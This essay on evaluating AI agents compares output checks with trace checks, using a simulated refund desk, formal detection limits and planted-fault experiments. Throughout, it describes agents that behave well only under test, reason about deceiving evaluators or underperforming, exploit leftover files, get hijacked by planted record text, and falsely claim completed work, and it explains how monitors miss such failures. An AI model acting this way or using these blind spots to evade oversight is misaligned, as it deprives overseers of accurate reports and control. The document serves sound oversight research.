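# What output checks and trace checks catch in AI agents, and what both miss

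## What the two kinds of check look at

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. It queries a database, edits a file or issues a payment, then uses the result to choose the next call, sometimes thousands of times in a row. A run is one pass through a task, from the request to the agent's last message. Anyone who builds or uses agents has to decide afterwards whether a run went well. An output check tests what the run produced, which includes the final message and whatever the agent changed in databases or files. A trace check tests the record of the run, which includes each tool call, its arguments, what the tool returned and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning that the model wrote down.

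Output checks are far more common than trace checks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report only whether the final result was right, and that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) points out that developers also use the results of output checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a run with a mistake that the check misses can earn the same reward as a correct one.

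### One refund and three views of it

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a refund task short enough to follow step by step. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure for handling a customer's refund request: verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check eligibility, refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, and reply, claiming only what the t tools' answers support. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case instead. Suppose the order cost €120 and the shop keeps a 10% restocking fee, so €108 is due.

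The refund tool rejects an order that does not exist, an order already refunded, or an amount above the order total, but it does not check eligibility. Mohammadi left that check out on purpose because real payment interfaces lack one too. An agent can therefore issue a refund without ever checking eligibility.

A check's view is the part of the run that it receives. The same language model can serve in very different checks depending on its view. For this reason, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of agents that read and write health records, defines a judge as the combination of a model, a view and an instruction.

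A reply check is the narrowest, covering only the customer's request and the agent's final message, "Your refund of €108 is on its way." It can catch a reply that answers the wrong question, contradicts itself or leaves the request unresolved, but it can't show whether any money was sent.

A state check queries the shop's database after the run and compares the result with what should be there, in this case one refund of €108 against this order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If the agent refunds €120 but writes €108 in its reply, a reply check misses the extra €12, while a state check finds it.

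Comparing the final database with a target is still an output check, because the database records the result of the run, not the steps the agent took. A refund of €108 leaves the same row whether or not the agent checked eligibility first. The reply needs checking too, because the agent can promise that a courier will call tomorrow without changing any row. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, tests both. It multiplies two scores of 0 or 1, one for a final database identical to the target and one for messages that contain the required information, such as the exact sums a customer asked about.

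A trace check looks at the steps the agent took. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into the agent's thought, the tool it picks, the input it passes to the tool, and the observation that comes back. With these four items for every step, a judge can easily see when an eligibility check is missing. The judge can be a set of fixed rules, a trained detector, a language model or a person.

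The thought is the least dependable of the four. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to written reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. *GroundEval* (2026) scores only observable actions, on the grounds that written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its decision. Traces are also limited because they record what the tools returned during the run, which is not necessarily what the database holds an hour later.

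A designer can use several of these checks at once. Anthropic's example of a refund task combines a state check (ticket resolved, refund processed), a list of required tool calls, a cap on the number of turns and a language model that grades the agent's tone and explanations. An agent that never checked eligibility would still satisfy the list of tool calls, because the list doesn't include an eligibility check. A trace check finds only what someone thought to look for or what a model reading the trace happens to notice.

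The sources use the word "outcome" differently. Anthropic uses it to mean the final state of the environment, but Mohammadi's "outcome judge" is given only the request and the reply, so it is a reply check.

### Four combinations of verdicts

An output check and a trace check on the same run can give four pairs of verdicts. Each cell in the table below describes one variant of the refund, assuming the output check covers both the reply and the database.

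| | Trace check passes | Trace check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output check passes | The agent follows the whole procedure, refunds €108 and says so. | The agent refunds €108 and says so, but never checks eligibility. |
| Output check fails | The agent follows the whole procedure and the refund tool reports success, but the payment fails later and the database holds no refund. | The eligibility check authorises €108 and the agent refunds €120. |

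Runs that pass the output check but fail the trace check (top right cell) are the usual reason to read traces. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such a run a corrupt success. Runs that fail the output check but pass the trace check (bottom left cell) are the reason not to rely on traces alone, though a run can also land there because the output check is wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the designers had foreseen. The evaluation as written scored this as a failure.

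These verdicts can be wrong. The top left cell contains sound runs as well as every failure that both checks miss, and we can't tell them apart from the two verdicts alone.

### Failure classes and where their signs appear

It helps to sort failures by where they leave evidence, because that determines which check could catch them. One run can belong to several classes, as when a hijacked agent also produces a wrong result.

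| Failure class | Variant of the refund run | Where the sign should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The agent refunds €120 where €108 is due. | The database; also the trace, where the refund call does not match the authorised amount |
| False claim | The agent issues no refund and writes that the money is on its way. | The mismatch between the reply and the database, or between the reply and the trace |
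| Skipped procedure | The agent refunds €108 without checking eligibility. | The trace, as a missing call |
| Shortcut to the right answer | The agent finds the figure of €108 in a file left over from an earlier test and copies it. | The trace, in where the figure came from |
| Harmful side effect | The agent refunds €108 and also refunds a second order that the customer never mentioned. | The database, outside the rows that the task concerns; also the trace, as an extra call |
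| Bad intent visible only in reasoning | The agent writes that it could overpay unnoticed, then does everything correctly. | The written reasoning |
| Hijacking | A note in the order record tells the agent to put another customer's address in the reply, and it does. | The trace, as planted text followed by a call that the request does not explain; often the reply or database as well |
| Doubly normal failure | A fraudster has altered the purchase date in the order record, and the agent correctly refunds an order that was never eligible. | Nowhere in the reply, the database rows under test or the trace |

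Catching a false claim requires comparing the agent's message with the end state, because the message alone can be polite, complete and confident. If the agent claims the whole task is done and the end state shows otherwise, the run is a false success, which Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes from corrupt success. Smaller claims are harder to catch. In one of the faults in Mohammadi's test desk, the agent issues a correct refund, then falsely says it has also cancelled a subscription. The refund row is right, so a state check that covers only refunds passes the run.

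Side effects do reach the database, but a state check catches them only if it covers the part they change. Abrich borrows two terms from program specification. The postcondition is that the requested records exist with the requested values, and the frame condition is that everything else stays as it was. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, one task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker got it twice, but the run still passed the benchmark's tests, which match requests to people without counting them. A state check that tests only the postcondition will miss such failures, even though it could in principle detect them from the saved data.

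Unlike skipping a procedure, taking a shortcut makes an agent's score overstate its ability, even if it breaks no written rule. An agent that relies on a leftover file, for example, won't have that file next time. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

Output checks cannot catch bad intent that never leads to an act. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its output is the same as that of an agent that never considered deception. They cite OpenAI's o3, which considered underperforming on a capability test before answering honestly. This counts as a failure here, even though nothing bad happened, because an evaluator who wants to predict the agent's next hundred runs would want to know about it.

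If the developer does not keep the reasoning, the same run leaves no sign in either view and becomes a doubly normal failure. Whether a failure is doubly normal therefore depends on the views as well as on the failure itself. A check could detect the fraudster's altered purchase date if its view also included the order record's edit history or an untouched backup. A designer who knows about a trick like this can add the missing data to the view, but when the trick is new, nobody yet knows what data to add, and both checks report a routine refund.

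### Four measures of a check

Suppose 10 of 100 runs are faulty and the other 90 are sound. A check flags 8 of the faulty runs and 9 of the sound ones.

The check flags 8 of the 10 faulty runs, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 9 of the 90 sound runs, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. Of the 17 runs it flags, 8 are faulty, so its precision is 47%.

The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), suits checks that give each run a suspicion score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a faulty and a sound run. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, the faulty run scores higher in 8 × 81 = 648 pairs, the two tie in 234, and the sound run scores higher in 18. The AUROC is therefore (648 + 117) / 900 = 0.85, compared with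 0.5 for guessing.

Precision depends heavily on how rare faults are, while the other three measures do not. If the same check examines 1,000 runs, 10 of them faulty, it will flag 8 faulty runs and 99 sound ones, so its precision falls to about 7%. Mohammadi makes the same calculation for two checks at a fault rate of 5%. For a reply check with a false-alarm rate of 33%, only 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. A trace check raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would make its precision 55%.

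Recall alone can be misleading, because a check that flags every run scores 100%. Experiments with planted faults can correct for this with paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the same runs without the fault.

### Why benchmarks began with outputs, and what traces cost

Agent benchmarks took the output check from older tests of language models, which posed a question and graded the answer. There were also practical reasons to keep it. Yao and colleagues explain that the same customer-service task can go through very different conversations, and that judging them often takes human evaluators. They avoided this by writing each task so that the company's policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database state, which makes grading a fast, objective comparison. This shifted work to writing the tasks, and they ran each retail task more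 than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find ambiguous instructions.

The τ-bench paper (2024) acknowledges that passing its final-state check might be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, since an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), τ-bench supports additional checks on actions and communication, but most tasks leave them out of the main reward, and researchers still normally report the final-state result.

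The obvious trace check compares the agent's steps with a correct sequence. Anthropic advises against this as too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate, and recommends grading the product instead in many cases. On Mohammadi's test desk, a rule requiring the exact order of the reference solution caught all 50 planted faults of the kind it targeted and raised no false alarms on the scripted sound runs. When a real model drove the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the standard rules had passed. In 25 of those 27, the agent had escalated the case more than once. Listing every valid route in advance would fix the rigidity, but Kim and colleagues call the annotation prohibitively expensive.

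Looser rules take little compute but miss many failures. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tested a version of its checker that used only rule-based signals about each step's status, with no language model. This version detected a problem in 25 of 44 failed runs on one dataset and 9 of 29 on the retail half of τ-bench. Error messages are a poor guide to whether a run failed because agents often recover from errors, and a mistake in reasoning may not produce an error until much later.

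The remaining option is to read the traces. People cannot read every trace once there are thousands of runs, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling. A language model can read them all, but the time and money this takes grow with the length of the traces. Mohammadi's trace judge, a mid-sized model on a single workstation, needed about 10 seconds for a refund run of half a dozen steps, and about 30 when it voted three times. Traces from long tasks can run to a million tokens (word fragments), and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having the best models reread them while researchers refine their questions can be too expensive. They still think it is good value, because reading a few logs closely yields more information than spending the same money on extra runs. That seems right for a benchmark, which someone studies once. But a shop that wants to check every refund before issuing it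 has to pay for a reading each time, and the customer has to wait for the result.

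## Formal arguments: what the checks can and cannot tell apart

Some failures leave the same trace as a sound run, so even a better reader with an unlimited budget could not detect them by reading traces. The proof takes four steps. A slightly longer proof quantifies the harder case, where faulty and sound runs look nearly alike.

### Same view, same verdict

Take two refunds of €108 with the same request and, letter for letter, the same reply, one made after an eligibility check and one without. A reply check has to treat the two runs alike:

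1. The check computes its verdict from its view. It may also use chance, as a language model does when it samples its words.
2. Both runs give the check the same view.
3. The check therefore flags each run with the same probability, p.
4. Its paired discrimination is p − p = 0.

Mohammadi makes this argument about judges that read only the request and the reply, and the planted faults on that test desk support it. But the same four steps apply whatever the check reads. If two runs leave the same trace, a trace check flags both with the same probability. The same is true of a check that reads the reply, the database and the trace, if all three are identical in both runs.

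The proof allows any value of p. A check with p = 0.7 catches 70% of these failures, but it also flags 70% of the sound runs that look like them. The proof also assumes that the check uses only its view. Mohammadi notes that the argument doesn't cover a judge that can call tools or query the database, because whatever it fetches becomes part of its view.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of partitions, where an evaluator sorts all possible behaviour into groups it can tell apart, and how finely it does so limits what its verdicts can certify. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, shows that a fixed rule does best within one such group by always giving the answer that is right most often, and is wrong about the rest. If 95 of 100 runs that look the same to the evaluator are sound, the most accurate rule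 passes all 100, so it is right 95% of the time but finds none of the five failures.

### When the views differ a little

Most failures leave a sign some of the time. How well a check can use those signs depends on how much faulty and sound runs differ in how often they produce each view. The standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance (TV). For any set of views, a faulty run has some probability of producing a view in that set, and so does a sound run. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 when faulty and sound runs produce each view equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same view.

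Suppose a check's view contains only the number of eligibility calls in the trace, with these frequencies:

| Eligibility calls in the trace | Sound runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 35% |
| One | 80% | 60% |
| More than one | 15% | 5% |

A check that flags runs with no eligibility call has a recall of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a difference of 30 points. If it also flags runs with one call, recall rises to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 85%, so the difference shrinks to 10 points. No other choice of which runs to flag gives a larger difference than 30 points, so TV is 0.30.

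The general bound is that no check's recall minus its false-alarm rate can exceed TV. A check that always gives the same verdict on the same view is equivalent to a list of views that it flags. Its recall is the probability that a faulty run produces a view on the list, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a sound run does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible lists, so the difference for any one list can't exceed it. A check that uses chance is a random mixture of such lists, so its difference is an average of theirs and can't exceed TV either.

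*The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves the bound for monitors on a shared server, where one customer's private data may leak into another customer's response. The bound is on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound runs that pass. Balanced accuracy can be at most 1/2 + TV/2, which is 65% in the table above. The paper calls the inequality classical. It also identifies the rule that reaches the limit, which passes a view only if sound runs produce it more often than faulty ones do.

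To apply that rule, a designer has to know how often faulty runs produce each view. A few hundred examples may give a fair estimate for a familiar fault. A new attack has no examples, so nobody can compute TV or build the ideal check for it. Designers can use the bound to understand why checks fail, but rarely to predict how well a particular check will do.

A similar limit holds for AUROC, which can be at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 at a given TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case that reaches this limit. The paper is about detectors of machine-written text, but the algebra is the same for agent runs. AUROC is at most 0.755 when TV is 0.30, and at most 0.5 when TV is 0.

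### Reading both views together

By the data-processing inequality, anything computed from a set of data separates two cases no better than the data themselves. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses this result to show what a stock-ranking model's scores can reveal about a change in the market. In an agent's run, the output and trace together have a total variation distance (TV) at least as large as either alone. The inequality also covers every way of combining the verdicts of output and trace checks, whether by vote, by average score or by a third model that reads the other two verdicts. If the TV of the output and trace together is zero, no combination of checks on them can beat guessing.

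The output and the trace must be considered together because a failure can look normal in each but be obvious when they are compared. Suppose the desk owes customers €40 or €60 equally often. In a sound run, the amount in the reply matches the amount in the log. In a faulty run, the agent refunds one amount and reports the other.

| | Reply states €40 | Reply states €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows €40 | Half of sound runs | Half of faulty runs |
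| Log shows €60 | Half of faulty runs | Half of sound runs |

The reply gives €40 half the time whether or not the run is faulty, so the total variation distance (TV) between replies from faulty and correct runs is 0, and a check that reads only the reply cannot tell them apart. The same is true of the log alone. For the reply and log together, the TV is 1, so a check that reads both can catch every fault without a false alarm.

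Running two separate checks and combining their verdicts would not normally reveal whether the amounts agree. Sensibly tuned checks would each pass both amounts, so both checks pass whether or not the amounts match. Combining verdicts does work if each check flags €60 and we look for runs where only one check raised a flag. But each check would then flag half of all sound runs, and its verdict would simply encode the amount. Detecting a mismatch still requires comparing the actual figures from both sides.

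A failure is therefore doubly normal in the strict sense only if the output and the trace look normal together. A single judge that receives both still has to compare them, and a language model may not do so.

The same argument applies when a developer adds the model's written reasoning to a view. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the uplift from reading it as the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the reasoning minus that of the best possible monitor with the prompt alone. A monitor can gain from the reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the output that the prompt does not. The paper also measures the gap between this ideal monitor and practical ones of limited capacity. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is one proposal for narrowing such gaps. *What Lies Beyond Perception*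 describes it as an attempt to help the judge draw distinctions it can't draw unaided.

### Four reasons why a failure can look normal in both views

#### The fault is dormant during the test

An agent may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem. Two hypotheses about an agent's values are equivalent under a test if they lead to the same distribution over everything the evaluator observes. No decision rule that uses only those observations can then tell them apart, even if they imply very different behaviour outside the test. The observations may already include complete interaction traces, so adding a trace check doesn't help.

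Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but diverged when the context only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are. The behavior need not be strategic either, because a model that has overfitted to the style of test prompts produces the same evidence as one that deliberately behaves differently during tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) adds that the problem lasts as long as a test contains any hint that it is a test.

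A dormant fault stays hidden only until it becomes active. If an agent pays correct refunds in a test shop but overpays a friend's account in the live shop, the live database will clearly show the overpayment to anyone still checking it.

#### Every step is permitted

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give two security rules that look alike but need different checks. Access control requires every operation to be within the requester's rights, so a check can judge each step of a run separately. The other rule forbids a system to write to the network after it has read from a file. Each action is allowed on its own and only the order breaks the rule, so a check that judges each step separately misses the violation.

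A trace check that reads the whole sequence can catch this if someone has written the rule or the model reading the trace applies it unprompted. It can't catch the fraudster's altered purchase date, because the steps in that case are in the right order too.

#### The record omits the act

A trace contains only what the logging software wrote down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a transcript with two assistant messages and two apparent tool responses. Such a transcript usually can't establish whether the first request reached the payment service, whether the service committed it, or whether the response was safely stored before a restart. The shop may have paid once, twice or not at all. If the shop's database copies its figures from those same responses, a state check of that database can't tell these cases apart either.

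Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, deliberately removed parts of the traces. They generated workflows in which the system had to update one particular record, and planted a reference to a different, equally valid record at an early step. The wrong reference took effect several steps later, and a final test then reported the error. They made 108 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair ended with the same symptom but had the fault planted in different places. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the fields showing which reference the system had chosen, the two traces in each pair became byte-for-byte identical.

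With the full trace, five frontier models correctly named the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Without the decision fields, every model scored zero. Identical views alone would still allow a score of 50%, because a model that named one of the two true origins would be right for half of each pair. The zeros therefore partly reflect where the models looked for the fault. Zhu and Pu also built pairs that were indistinguishable even with a richer view, and told the models to abstain when the evidence did not determine the origin. Two of the five still named a single origin every time.

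These faults were not doubly normal, because the final error remained in the record. With much coarser views of the record, including two limited to the fields of common logging standards, the models still detected failed runs almost perfectly, but they located the origin of the failure in at most 0.5% of cases. A record can show that a run failed but leave out what the agent did.

#### The harm shows only across many runs

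Some rules apply to the whole set of a system's possible runs, not to single runs. Clarkson and Schneider call these rules hyperproperties, and they use "trace property" for a rule that each run satisfies or violates on its own. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a simple hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how long the others took.

Information leaks are the important case for agents. Noninterference, a confidentiality rule, requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. To decide whether a run is allowed, we need to know whether the system would also produce a second run with the high-clearance commands removed and the same events visible to low-clearance users. Even a complete trace of the first run can't show this.

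For example, a program that chooses freely among outputting 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs, 0 and 1, whatever the secret is. It therefore satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely, but the harmless program could have produced every run of this leaking program. So a check that never flags a run of the harmless program can't flag any run of the leaking one, even if the check has access to the secret.

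Suppose company policy lets a refund agent promise payment within three days or within five. If the agent promises five days whenever someone else in the customer's household is under investigation for fraud, and three days otherwise, anyone who knows the pattern can infer this private fact from the promise. Each reply is polite, true and within policy, and each trace contains the right calls in the right order. A rule against the leak has to compare runs that differ only in whether there is an investigation. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* surveys logics that can state such rules by referring to several traces at once.

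### How doubly normal failures distort the count of misses

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can underestimate how many failures both miss. Suppose a developer has 1,000 failed runs, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are doubly normal. Each check misses 20% of the ordinary failures, independently of the other. For simplicity, assume that neither check raises false alarms, so both miss all 100 doubly normal runs.

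| | 900 ordinary failures | 100 doubly normal failures | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check misses | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Trace check misses | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Both miss | 36 | 100 | 136 |

Each check misses 28% of all failures, and both miss 13.6%, compared with the 7.8% (0.28 × 0.28) expected if their misses were independent. The checks are independent within each column of the table, but their misses are correlated when the two columns are combined, because a miss by one check makes the failure more likely to be doubly normal.

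In practice the developer has only the flags, not this table. A common way to estimate a total from two incomplete counts is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. The output check and the trace check each catch 720 failures, and 576 are on both lists, so the trace check caught 80% of the failures the output check caught. If it catches 80% of all failures, the total is 720 / 0.8 = 900.

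The estimate leaves out all 100 doubly normal failures, because the overlap between two checks gives no evidence about failures that neither can catch. The two lists together contain 864 different failures. The checks actually miss 136 failures and catch 86.4%, but the developer concludes that they miss 36 and catch 96%.

More checks on the same views won't fix this. A third check that independently misses 20% of the ordinary failures would cut the joint misses from 136 to about 107, and five checks would cut them to just over 100. Further checks would cost money and catch almost no additional failures.

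### Shared errors among programs and among models

The example assumed that the checks miss ordinary failures independently. Software engineers made the same assumption in the 1970s and 1980s about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, combining three mediocre programs can produce a very reliable system.

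Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested 28th version.

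Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level.

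The students had not copied from each other. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line from the angle between them. More than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 of those cases too. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Another possibility is that testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions.

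They limited the conclusion to this one application, and claimed only that a calculation based on independence may overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless. Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that N-version programming has come back now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

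Language models used as judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors across ten model judges and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. This makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula for averaging correlated errors: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. By that formula, any number of judges with this correlation would be less informative than five independent ones. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

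*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found a similar pattern. Models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, and also if they are individually accurate, so the two best models from two companies may still not provide independent checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried a different type of judge, a cheaper and faster "decision model", and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including habits from shared training data and disagreement among human raters, but can't separate them.

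An output check and a trace check have an advantage over these panels because they use different evidence, so the 0.21 may not apply to them. But if the same model runs both checks, they share its blind spots. A developer should therefore measure how much their errors overlap on faults whose answer is known before assuming that the overlap is small. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. Such a set can reveal shared errors on known kinds of fault, but it cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of.

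### Flagging when either check objects, or only when both do

Two checks can disagree, so a developer needs a rule for what counts as a flag. The right choice depends partly on precision, which falls as failures become rarer. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula. If a share π of runs is faulty, and a check has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then

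precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If a check has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and 2% of runs are faulty, the share of flags that are real is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 0.075. The check raises about twelve false alarms for every real failure it finds. One of the hijack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues measured did about as badly. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.6% for half the flags to be real at the same recall and fault rate.

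Now take two such checks whose errors are independent, and give them 10,000 runs, of which 200 are faulty.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 20% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| Flag if either check objects | 96% | 36% | 192 | 3,528 | 5.2% |
| Flag only if both object | 64% | 4% | 128 | 392 | 24.6% |

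Recall minus false-alarm rate is 60 points in all three rows, so with these numbers, combining the verdicts does not separate faulty from sound runs any better on that measure. It only changes the balance between missed failures and false alarms. A shop that issues small refunds and has two people to review flags will probably prefer to flag a run only when both checks do. If a missed failure could empty the company's account, it makes more sense to flag a run when either check does, and to have a larger review team.

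The table assumes that every failure leaves signs in both the output and the trace, which favours the rule that requires both flags. A corrupt success leaves a sign only in the trace, so the output check flags it 20% of the time, the same rate as for sound runs. The trace check alone catches 80% of these failures. Requiring both flags lowers that to 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, while accepting either flag raises it to 84%.

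Flagging a run when any check objects helps less if the checks are copies of each other. Mohammadi sampled the same trace judge three times on each run. A majority vote missed 42 of the 50 runs where the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. In 32 of those 42, none of the three samples had objected, so no voting rule could have caught them. Flagging if any sample objected raised recall on this fault from 16% to 36% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. At a fault rate of 5%, precision over all fault types fell from 82% to 70%. Mohammadi chose the rule after seeing the votes, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

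### Widening the view

The main reply to these arguments is that the bound depends on the data a check is given, and a check can be given more. Two runs that a reply check cannot distinguish may leave the database in different states, and two runs that leave the database in the same state may differ in the payment provider's own log. By the data-processing inequality, extra data can raise TV or leave it unchanged, so it never lowers the limit on how well a judge can perform. A real judge has limited capacity, though, and may still do worse with a longer input.

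Checking more runs can make it easier to tell a faulty agent from a sound one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows how small differences add up. Suppose the probability that some feature appears in a run is higher by δ for a faulty agent than for a sound one. Count how often the feature appears over n independent runs, and flag the agent if the count is above the midpoint between the counts expected from a sound agent and a faulty one. The chance of missing a faulty agent is then at most e^(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.1, this upper limit is 61% after 100 runs and below 1% after 1,000.

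The same approach works on the program that always outputs the secret bit. If the harmless program picks its three options equally often, its output matches the secret in two runs out of three. It would match twenty times in a row only about once in 3,300 attempts, so someone who sees the secret and twenty matching outputs has good reason to suspect a leak, which a single run could not give them.

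More runs of the same kind do not help when δ is exactly zero, as it is for an agent whose fault stays dormant throughout the test. Santos-Grueiro concludes that resolving such cases requires information beyond the agent's inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model. Another option is to change the agent's situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

So the only failure that every possible view must miss is one that makes no difference anywhere. This answers the formal argument, but it gives a designer no way to know which data to add to catch a new trick.

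## Experiments with planted faults

To measure what a check misses, a researcher needs to know which runs are faulty, and one way to know is to plant the faults. The researcher takes a correct run, changes one step, replays the run so that the tools respond to the change, and runs the check on each version separately. The check has detected the fault if it flags the faulty version and passes the original. If it flags both, something else in the run triggered it.

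Software engineers have planted faults in code to check their tests since the 1970s, a method called mutation testing. With planted faults, nobody has to label runs by hand, which is error-prone. The method also provides a control, the same run without the fault, which isn't available for natural failures.

The usual score is paired discrimination, introduced earlier. A perfect check scores +1, and a check that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.

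### Six faults at a refund desk

Mohammadi built the refund desk described earlier for this kind of test. A fixed script produces the correct runs, so they contain no model mistakes. The cases cover six scenarios: a full-price refund, a refund minus a restocking fee, an expired refund window, a non-refundable item, an order that belongs to another customer, and an order the shop has already refunded. Only the first two should end in a refund, and the script escalates the other four.

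A second program makes one edit to the script's list of tool calls and runs the edited list on a fresh copy of the desk. If the edited call looks up the policy on a product that doesn't exist, it fails, just as it would for a real agent.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Is the end state still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool: the agent looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | Yes |
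| Invented product code: the agent requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Skipped check: the agent refunds the order total without checking eligibility | No | Yes at full price, no if a restocking fee applies |
| Wrong amount: the agent refunds the order total although the check authorised less | No | No |
| Early stop: the agent neither refunds nor escalates, and says it is looking into the matter | Yes | No |
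| Invented promise: the agent adds a false sentence to a correct reply | Yes | Yes |

The end state here covers only the refund or escalation, so an invented promise doesn't make it wrong. Mohammadi planted each fault 50 times and added 100 clean runs, for a total of 400.

Five judges assessed all 400. The first was a set of eight fixed rules, such as requiring a passed eligibility check before any refund. The reply judge was Qwen 2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters ("14B"), which received only the customer's request and the final reply. Its instructions said not to treat its inability to see the steps as evidence of a fault. The step judge was the same model, given the full trace and told to check each step against the procedure. Mohammadi also gave the step judge's prompt to Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The fifth judge used the three-sample majority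 vote described earlier, which brought no measurable gain.

### Results by fault type

The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in brackets.

| Planted fault | Fixed rules | Reply judge (14B) | Step judge (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0% (0.00) | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Invented product code | 100% (+1.00) | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Skipped check | 100% (+1.00) | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
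| Wrong amount | 100% (+1.00) | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Early stop | 100% (+1.00) | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Invented promise | 0% (0.00) | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
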